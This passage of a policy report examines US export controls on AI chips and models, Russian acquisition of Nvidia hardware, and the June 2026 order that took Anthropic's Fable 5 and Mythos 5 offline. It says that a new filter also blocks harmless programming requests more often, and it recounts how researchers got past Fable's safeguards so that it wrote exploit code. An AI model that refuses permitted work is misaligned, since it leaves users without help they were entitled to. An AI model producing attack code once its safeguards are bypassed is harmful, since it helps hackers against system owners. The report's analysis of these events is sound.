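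BIS may be able to apply an older rule to some small rentals. It now maintains that the 2023 controls have always covered chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, including one that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. This test has no minimum size, so a Russian company that rented 300 of the 400 chips in a small data centre could fall under the old rule despite being far below the new limit. BIS wants companies that have broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deals contestable, and companies that relied on the usual reading would have good reason to contest them.

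Hidden ownership is probably the largest weakness. The rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but a Russian buyer can set up a company in Kyrgyzstan or Dubai in a local director's name, and its documents will look in order to the data centre's operator. Katten warns its clients about brokers and resellers who don't reveal their customers. A reseller may divide a few hundred chips among dozens of users and, much like the resellers of Claude accounts, know little more about them than a card number and an email address. The supplier has to ask who owns a customer, but it can't easily tell whether the answer is true.

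The rule is also about exports, so it appears not to cover a restricted company that rents chips located in the United States, since the chips are not exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill considered by Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access itself. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law.

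### Can BIS license a service?

The bill has not become law, which is awkward for BIS because the agency had supported it. Critics can ask why BIS, if it needed a new law to control remote access in January, no longer needed one in November. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that for nearly twenty years BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

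The government responds that it is still controlling chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country, and BIS has long refused licences because of how a buyer planned to use an item. On this view, renting computing power to a Chinese company is another forbidden use of an American chip. BIS describes the rule as a "logical extension" of the existing ban on sending such chips to the same companies' foreign offices.

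This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, where the supplier is exporting something and the data centre's plans concern how it will be used. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns, because BIS has to call it a transfer when a different customer logs in, even though the chips don't move and their owner doesn't change. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition an existing data centre would break if it carried on without a licence after the 90 days.

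The threat may still work. A data centre that serves AI customers has to buy new chips every few years, and most of the best ones are subject to American rules. Few operators would give up their next order from Nvidia to dispute the meaning of "transfer". An operator that has already decided to use Chinese chips or buy smuggled ones has much less to lose.

### Objections from industry and the government's case

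Most of the detailed criticism so far comes from law firms, which advise the affected companies and have an interest in making the rule sound difficult, but some of their points are plainly right. WilmerHale calls the limit of 12 million TPP notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that much computing power without a licence under its allowance for small orders. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the old allowance was for a shipment to a customer and the new limit is for access by restricted companies. But a large cloud provider could easily pass the new limit without intending to train anyone's frontier model.

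The checks on customers will be expensive. Data centre operators have to know who controls their customers, whether those customers train models for somebody else, and how much computing power each uses across linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the chips they rent to restricted companies from the rest, which would leave some chips idle when demand shifts. Other parts of the rule, aimed at chips that foreign companies design and have made in third countries, also affect friendly states. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips who don't already have American approval.

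A broader objection to the controls is that foreign products, including Chinese ones, will replace American ones. A member of Congress passed on this warning from a company in comments on the 2022 rule, which set the first China controls. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. The danger is greater with rented computing power, because a customer can change provider without moving any equipment. But for now customers have few alternatives, since a foreign data centre with controlled American chips has to follow the same rule as an American one.

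The government argues that a ban on shipping chips achieves little if the same buyer can rent them abroad. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop restricted companies from using remote access to get round the existing controls. The rule also cites the risk that they could use rented chips to train models for weapons development, hacking and disinformation. There is good evidence that Chinese companies were renting chips abroad, so the rule addresses a real gap. BIS's announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual remark as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

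The rest of the policy is inconsistent with this case, which weakens it. Since January, a Chinese company can apply to have H200s delivered to China, and BIS will consider the application on its merits. If the same company wants them for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will refuse. American officials can inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China, so if the aim were only to know who uses the chips, it would make more sense to treat the Malaysian application more leniently.

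## Chips that reach Russia and what they can do

Russian companies still buy American chips despite the export controls. Most of the evidence comes from trade records, which are more reliable for confirming that goods arrived than for counting the chips inside them.

### What the trade records show

In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle published an analysis of customs data on Nvidia products. Russian companies had bought at least €100 million worth since February 2022, according to Minfin's *Чипы Nvidia оказались в российских ракетах и дронах* (2026). The sellers were more than 300 companies, most often Chinese, but also from the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia. Most of the goods were already on American or European sanctions lists when they were shipped to Russia. Some of the buyers work directly for the arms industry.

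Most of the sellers delivered Nvidia goods only once. The United States or the EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of them, but this probably had little effect on sellers that had already made their only sale. The Moscow procurement manager who used Claude was looking for intermediaries to arrange detours like these.

Two of the companies are Finnish. Luminor sent Nvidia chips from Finland at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg firm under EU sanctions. Luminor's head denies an accusation that he broke sanctions. Finnlife acted as agent for a shipment of Nvidia computer equipment from Turkey to Mayak, according to LB.ua's *Росія закупила продукції Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро в обхід санкцій* (2026). An agent usually arranges customs papers and transport, so a European firm can help with a delivery that never enters its own country. Finnlife's owner has denied breaking sanctions and says EU customs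 authorities cleared all the company's cargoes.

We can't tell from Yle's total of $108 million how many chips Russia received or how powerful they were. Tom's Hardware's *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* notes that the types of chip are unclear. That sum would buy about 415 servers with eight H100 chips each, at the 2024 price of $260,000 per server on one route, or more than 200,000 small modules at an assumed $500 each.

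That 2024 route went through Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company, and was worth almost three times as much as everything Yle counted. In *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) analysed trade data for Bloomberg News and found that Shreya had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to two Russian trading companies between April and August 2024, for about $300 million. All 998 servers with available specifications had Nvidia H100s. Shipping documents for at least 834 of the servers listed Malaysia as the country of origin. The exports were legal in India, though American re-export rules still applied to the chips.

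A single route can exceed Yle's total most likely because of how customs forms name the goods. Shreya's goods were Dell servers, so a search for Nvidia products could miss them, even though the Nvidia chips inside account for much of the price. Yle may also have had access to different customs records. Either way, its figure is a minimum.

Russian sales figures also suggest a much larger trade. The server maker Yadro estimates that customers in Russia spent about 60 billion roubles, or roughly $700 million, on new AI servers in 2025, according to CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026). Its competitor Fplus puts the market at 30 to 40 billion roubles. Even the lowest estimate is about three times Yle's total, and it covers one year, while Yle's covers nearly five. Part of the money pays for memory, ordinary processors and assembly. However, an executive at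 the Russian software company Astra told the newspaper Vedomosti that all Russian-made AI servers run on foreign graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work.

### An offer of 80 servers on Telegram

On 12 October 2026 the Chinese reseller Foshan Runli Technology, or Runli Tech, advertised 80 Nvidia B300 servers with eight chips each, 640 in all, on its Russian-language Telegram channel. Runli Tech claimed the servers were in Malaysia and offered to send them to Russia through Hong Kong. WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, counted dozens of Runli Tech's adverts for restricted hardware since November 2025, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*.

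WireScreen reports no price from Runli. In April 2026, Pan, Mo and Chen of Reuters found that a B300 server cost about $1 million in China, nearly double the earlier price, because a crackdown on smuggling had reduced supply. At that price, the 80 servers would have cost about $80 million, or three quarters of Yle's total for almost five years.

An advert is weak evidence of a sale, because a reseller can advertise servers it doesn't have. WireScreen also checked trade data, which showed that Runli had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over the past three years. The records don't include the maker of the processors, so WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips. One customer in the records is PSK Patriot, a St Petersburg electronics company that says it supplies equipment under state defence orders. The EU sanctioned it in October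 2026. So Runli very probably sells computer hardware to Russia's defence industry, but it is not known whether Runli has ever delivered a B300.

American law already required a licence for the last leg of Runli's route, into Russia. The American rule of November 2026 makes the route harder because the servers now also need a licence to be transferred within Malaysia. On the day the rule took effect, Runli told its followers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed legal re-export.

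Other sellers were also short of stock in November. The YouTube channel Gamers Nexus published a message in which a Chinese factory asked an American computer company for H100 and H200 cards for Russian customers. The company refused because its staff could have gone to prison. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія в обхід санкцій закупила чипів Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро* reports that the intermediaries had exhausted the supply in China and were trying to place urgent orders abroad. One message can't show how widespread the shortage was, but it fits the rise in Chinese prices.

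### Chips in drones and chips in data centres

Nvidia sells very different products, and press reports about "Nvidia chips in Russia" often mix them up. The Nvidia products found in wrecked weapons are mostly Jetsons, which are computer modules about the size of a bank card, made for robots, cameras and drones. The current Orin generation has 4 to 64 gigabytes of memory and generally uses no more than 60 watts. An H100 can draw 700 watts and needs a server, heavy cooling and a fast network.

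According to Sokolov, the Russian V2U drone carries one of these small modules, a Jetson Orin, along with parts from Intel, Sony and other companies, and uses them to navigate without GPS and coordinate with other drones. The module runs image-recognition programs on the drone itself, so the drone can continue when jamming cuts its radio link. Ukrainian investigators have also found Nvidia parts in an S-71 missile, as UNN's *Russian companies purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia components* reports. They have catalogued at least nine Nvidia components among more than 5,000 foreign-made parts from Russian weapons. These numbers don't show how many weapons have such modules, since investigators can only list the surviving parts they recover.

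Limits on a chip's computing power do little to keep Jetsons from Russia. The most powerful Jetson Orin has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,100, far below the limits for China, so an ordinary buyer in China can generally get one without a licence. Sending it on to Russia breaks American rules, but the module fits in an envelope, and one order can equip a batch of drones.

A Jetson with 16 gigabytes of memory can run a small language model of about 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each, enough for the kind of onboard model that the Russian drone team wanted. It can't train a large model or handle a ministry's workload. That takes a machine like the Delta Sprut XL, a server from Delta Computers that holds up to 20 H200s. The founder has acknowledged that the company still depends on foreign chips, and says its contribution is the design that fits so many of them into one machine.

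### How many chips Russia has

The most often quoted count of GPUs at Sberbank, Russia's largest AI developer, comes from one anonymous source. *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) cites an expert with inside knowledge of the bank, who said it had accumulated about 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which published the article, could not confirm the number, and the expert didn't specify the type of chip. By comparison, Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 GPUs in 2024 alone.

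In March 2026 the Russian technology company T1 estimated that commercial data centres across Russia were using the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, and that companies had about 8,000 more on their own premises, according to CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026). The A100 is Nvidia's main data-centre chip from 2020.

T1's total of about 18,000 is probably too low. The 998 Shreya servers that Bloomberg confirmed held 7,984 H100s. An H100 does about 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100, so these servers alone come to about 25,000 A100-equivalents. T1 used official statistics on companies' technology spending and other public data, and companies that bought smuggled servers have good reason not to disclose them. Some of the servers may also have gone to military users or left Russia again.

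T1's own market figures support the same conclusion. T1 puts Russian spending on AI accelerators in 2025 at about 63 billion roubles, roughly $750 million, which would buy more than 70,000 A100-equivalents at the price of Shreya's servers. Prices have risen since those servers were sold, and some of the money went on weaker chips, but these seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. Russia's real stock is more likely to be several tens of thousands of A100-equivalents, though this is a rough guess and could be off by a factor of two or more.

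New supply may have fallen sharply since 2024. According to Kodik, a Russian AI firm, grey imports of GPU servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while delivery times grew from two months to six. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) published these figures through a company that sells servers and benefits if customers worry about shortages. The 2024 figure is plausible, since Shreya alone shipped over 1,100 servers in five months. The 2026 figure would mean that Runli's single offer was about as large as a year's imports. Kodik's count may leave out chips that Russian manufacturers import separately and install themselves.

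A Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data, republished by To Vima, also found that Russian imports of GPUs and similar chips had fallen, by 84 per cent from before the war. Trade statistics tend to record complete servers under a different heading from loose chips, so the analysis could have missed a route like Shreya's.

Russia has also lost some of its capacity at home. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centres that accounted for about 11 per cent of the country's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The companies have restored most services, but full repairs could take up to six months. The number of AI chips burned is not known. Owners of grey imports also can't claim on Nvidia's warranty when a chip fails for ordinary reasons.

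### What these chips could train

The computing that a group of chips can put into training a model is a simple product:

$$C = n \times s \times u \times t$$

Here n is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each can do per second, u is utilisation and t is the time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40 per cent is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. If Sberbank's 9,000 chips are A100s, each doing 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, then 90 days of training gives:

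9,000 × 312,000,000,000,000 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table applies the same calculation to the other figures and compares the results with 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that American rules have used to identify the largest models. The last row is a hypothetical American cluster of 100,000 B200s, smaller than the largest real ones.

| Chips | 16-bit operations per second, each | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
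|---|---|---|---|
| 640 B300s (Runli's advert) | 2,250 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 years |
| 9,000 A100s (Sberbank, as reported) | 312 trillion | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 years |
| 18,000 A100-equivalents (T1's estimate for Russia) | 312 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 years |
| 7,984 H100s (Shreya's confirmed servers) | 989 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1 year |
| 100,000 B200s (assumed American cluster) | 2,250 trillion | 7.0 × 10²⁶ | 13 days |

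The rows for Russia can't be added together, because Sberbank may own some of Shreya's servers and T1's total may include some of both. The totals are also generous, because they are calculated as if all the chips sat in one place on a fast network, worked on nothing else for the whole period and never broke down. The actual chips belong to many owners, who mostly bought them to run models for customers. But if Sberbank's 9,000 GPUs are H100s, its 90-day total rises to 2.8 × 10²⁵.

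Even so, a Russian company could train a fairly large model from scratch. Shreya's H100s could repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in about 15 days. Sberbank's chips, if they are A100s, would need at least six weeks, and probably longer because A100s can't use the 8-bit arithmetic that sped up DeepSeek's run. On these numbers, Sberbank's claim to have trained recent versions of GigaChat from scratch is believable. Keeping up with American developers would be harder, because they also run many experiments before each final run and need much more computing for the reinforcement learning that follows.

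Sberbank hopes to narrow the gap with a new supercomputer, on which it may spend at least 500 billion roubles (more than $6 billion), according to sources cited in Vedomosti's *Сбербанк планирует создать третий суперкомпьютер за 500 млрд рублей* (2026). The bank didn't comment. If half of the $6 billion went on B300 servers at $1 million each, it would buy 3,000 servers containing 24,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under two months. The main difficulty would be finding that many servers, nearly three times what Shreya shipped in 2024 and far more than Kodik believes entered Russia in 2026. The machine would also need power and space, and Moscow's data centres are about 95 per cent full.

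### Why running a model takes so much less

For each token, a language model does roughly two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each weight. The much larger difference is in the number of tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has about 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens:

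6 × 32,000,000,000 × 15,500,000,000,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Now suppose that 2,000 officials, roughly the number with access to the Russian Defence Ministry's language model, each ask K2 50 questions a day. A question and its answer, with any documents attached, come to 5,000 tokens. The officials then use 500 million tokens a day:

2 × 32,000,000,000 × 500,000,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At that rate they would take about 250 years to use as much computing as Moonshot used to train the model. If they all work the same ten hours and the chips run at only 10 per cent of their top speed, which is common when a model writes its answers one token at a time, the ministry needs about nine H200s, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. Even for a few users, it would need at least one server to hold the model in memory.

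The 20 H200s in a full Delta Sprut XL would take about 400 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but they could run K2 for about 4,400 officials. Runli's 640 B300s, if they exist, could run it for more than 300,000. The number of officials served would fall if they used AI agents, which may process millions of tokens on one task. Still, export controls that let through a few hundred servers a year can greatly limit training while barely limiting office use.

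Fplus estimates that the public sector made 50 to 60 per cent of Russian AI-server purchases in 2025. WireScreen argues that advanced chips in Russia mainly serve the defence industry. That may be true of Runli's customers, but it is doubtful for Russia's advanced chips as a whole, because Sberbank and Yandex run large civilian services.

### Chinese chips and Russian factories

Chinese chips are Russia's most realistic alternative to smuggled American ones. During Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, Reuters reported. He didn't say which chip, but the most likely is Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei rates the 950PR version at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the speed of an H100.

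Sberbank has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, but its manufacturer, SMIC, discards a large share of the chips it makes because of defects. One per cent of that target would give Sberbank 7,500 chips, with the combined 8-bit speed of about 3,800 H100s. Whether it gets that many probably depends on how willing Beijing is to put a Russian customer ahead of Chinese ones. Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin declined to discuss the talks in June, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg.

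Vedyakhin also named software as an obstacle. Most AI programs use CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing code that runs on its chips. A team that moves to Huawei has to adapt its code, which often runs slower until engineers have tuned it again. T1's Kirill Bulgakov describes the cost as almost prohibitive for large corporate customers, though T1 would like them to rent computing power instead. The work is easier for someone who only wants to run a popular open-weight model, because others may have adapted it already. Russians are still interested in Chinese accelerators. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* compares them for readers facing what CNews calls a "microchip famine".

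Russia can't make comparable chips itself. Before the invasion, its chip designers relied on factories in Taiwan, but TSMC stopped supplying them almost immediately afterwards, as the Carnegie Endowment described in 2023. Russian manufacturers now aim to produce chips at 28 nanometres by 2030. The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means more components fit in the same area. The industry reached 28 nanometres in 2011, and today's leading AI chips use processes several generations ahead.

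A 28-nanometre factory would be of some use for AI. Google's first specialised AI chip, made at 28 nanometres in the mid-2010s, could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An H100 does about 21 times as many. A ministry with enough money and electricity could run small models on such chips but could not realistically train a large one. The chips would not replace the modules in drones either, since Nvidia's Jetson Orin is made at 8 nanometres.

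The government may have to relax its own rules on foreign hardware for now. CNews reported that in October 2026 a working group under a government subcommission proposed allowing foreign GPUs in the "trusted" systems that run state information services and critical infrastructure, because Russia has no GPUs of its own. The digital ministry replied that all the relevant agencies would have to agree and that the systems would still have to meet cybersecurity requirements.

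## Export controls on the models themselves

Chip controls affect models only indirectly, by making them harder to train or run. The United States has twice tried to control models directly. In January 2025 it published a rule on model weights that it never enforced, and in June 2026 it sent Anthropic an order that took two models offline worldwide for 18 days. China proposed controls of its own in October 2026.

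### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mostly with chips, but it also included the first American export control on model weights. It gave the weights of the most advanced closed models their own classification number on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2025), the control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

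Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, could use an exception. It even let them store weights in secure data centres in most other countries, though not in Russia or China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would by default refuse licences for almost everyone else. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips, so exporting a closed model from Paris or Abu Dhabi could have required an American licence.

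In practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled where developers could store model weights and how well they had to guard them. The agency worried that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, but it wanted people abroad to keep using American models through apps and programming interfaces. The rule therefore did not restrict hosted access, and it would not have affected a Russian using a bought Claude account.

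Published weights were exempt, in line with how American export rules treat public software in general. A closed model that a company had built on published weights was also exempt if the extra training was small: up to 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Finally, the rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. A closed model trained with C operations therefore needed a licence only if:

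$$C \ge \max\left(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}}\right)$$

Here C_open is the number of operations used to train the largest published model. Suppose C_open is 5 × 10²⁵. The threshold is then 10²⁶, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations needs a licence. If another developer publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, the closed model no longer needs a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards" with open releases.

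The exemption makes sense, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But the number of training operations is a poor measure of how good a model is. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026. Kimi K3, which developers preferred to every leading American model for some coding work, would not have moved the threshold. The rule would have kept restricting exports of American models even after comparable Chinese ones were free to download.

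When BIS published the rule, it believed that no existing model met the criteria. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress, National Law Review reports.

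BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The new provisions cover chips and their use, and include no replacement for ECCN 4E091.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable before release, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of its safeguards. With the right prompt, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This technique reportedly triggered the government's order, and no Russian case is known to have played a part.

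According to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the is-informed letter barring foreign nationals from both models unless the company obtained a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online.

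Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and Fable remained unavailable. About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

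On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

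Mythos came back more slowly. In July the licence requirement had gone, but only approved American institutions could use the model, and Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit its other partners at home and abroad. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) notes that the company launched Mythos 5.2 alongside Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic is not known to have opened the Mythos line to the public, and neither 5.2 model is known to need an export licence. But Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back and could do so in another private letter.

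### A rule about military intelligence, applied to everyone

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes on Mondaq (2026). The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the EAR also allows an is-informed letter if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China.

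The second power is the order's only direct connection with Russia. According to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's letter cited this risk but did not explain what foreign military intelligence agencies would do with the models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear some factual basis. It also says that using this section to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, is unprecedented.

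The Russian cases suggest a reason for such a broad order. Anthropic already refused customers in Russia, but Russian hackers and drone developers got in by appearing to be somewhere else. An order covering only Russian military intelligence would have required the company to do what it was already failing to do. But a ban on all foreigners has the same weakness, because a Russian officer who can pass for a customer in Singapore can probably also use an American's account.

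### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The order depended on a disputed reading of the law. BIS regulates both shipments abroad and "deemed exports", which occur when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. To restrict Fable's foreign users on this basis, BIS had to treat using a hosted model as an export or a release of technology.

Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) considers three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

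The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are exports. The EAR define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable sends a customer abroad working attack code, the answer might be controlled technology. This theory fits what the government feared, but it covers only dangerous answers, which most of Fable's users weren't asking for. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not their answers, and didn't specify which controlled items the answers might help someone develop.

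Harvard Law Review expects the government to argue that access alone can transfer the technology, because a user can copy a model's abilities by questioning it, a method called distillation. The Chinese campaigns show that this happens in practice. But Alibaba needed millions of exchanges, while an ordinary customer sends a few dozen. The argument would also make almost any American chatbot an export, since every hosted model can be distilled.

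BIS's own past statements are the main obstacle to the access theory. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, and all three were still on its website in mid-2026. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is a similarly laborious form of extraction, so Harvard Law Review doubts that the mere possibility of it can make access a release. The pending Remote Access Security Act poses the same problem for BIS here as it does with rented chips.

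The November rule on rented computing power doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on chips being exported, and no chip leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model running in Virginia.

Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, saying that it had lost overnight the model at the centre of its work (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case in early July, after the order was lifted (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The government's legal theory therefore remains untested in court, and the government is free to use it again.

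### Secrecy, due process and the government's reasons

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes how Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese buyers, often before it issued a public rule. The secrecy of these letters matters more when a letter takes a product away from millions of people than when it concerns one seller and a few buyers. Nothing about the June order appeared in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules, and the public learned the letter's contents from the press.

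On 18 June, two members of Congress from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and the conditions for restoring access. They also asked whether other available models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process the law requires for controls on emerging technologies.

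Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that such letters didn't require one. He denied that the order was a response to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He expected more rules on the release of frontier models but said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

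The best argument for a private letter is that it is faster than public consultation. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If he was right, anyone who found the weakness could have exploited it during months of consultation.

The public evidence suggests that the danger was much smaller. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic wanted its product back, but more than 80 security executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, and the government has not published any evidence against it. Officials may have had secret information, but on the public evidence, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from other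 models, including Kimi K2.7, which the American government could not switch off.

Some commentators suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump had already told federal agencies in February to stop using the models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. But the government was also cautious about Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of approved customers because officials had asked it to. Unlike that request, the letter to Anthropic threatened penalties.

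That difference may not last. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. After the episode with Anthropic, Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. Spencer Fane argues that this makes the voluntary system coercive in practice. Lutnick's final letter sets no criteria for reimposing the licence requirement, so a developer can't know in advance what would trigger it. The letter also offers no hearing or appeal.

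### Allies and the off switch

At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron told President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, that would harm the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order, whether sensible or misguided, was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, because American customers lost the models too. But a French hospital or bank that depends on a model has the same problem whatever the motive, and when access partly returned on 26 June, it went to American organisations first.

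The order also seemed inconsistent with the government's chip policy. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out that Washington was willing to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the British from using the best American models (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Allies have few alternatives to American models. The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to National Law Review, so a foreign company that wants a strong model the United States cannot shut off will probably download a Chinese one. Chinese developers released two during this period, GLM-5.2 in mid-June and Kimi K3 in July. It would be hard to show that the order won them any customers, because their low prices attract users anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot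 stop frontier AI from spreading at all. Their claim is too sweeping for hosted models but close to true for published ones.

### Would such a control have stopped the Russian cases?

The June order would have stopped none of the documented cases. The Russian users in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports used weaker Claude models or ChatGPT, which the order did not cover. While Fable and Mythos were offline, the espionage group and the drone team could have kept using the models they already had.

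A broader order covering all Claude models might have interrupted them, but only because Anthropic would have had to shut down its whole service. If the company had instead checked every user's nationality, Russians would have had to find accounts in American names. They already buy verified accounts and use stolen logins, so the checks would mainly have raised the price of an account and the risk of losing it. The checks would also have missed the operator whose requests DeepSeek relayed.

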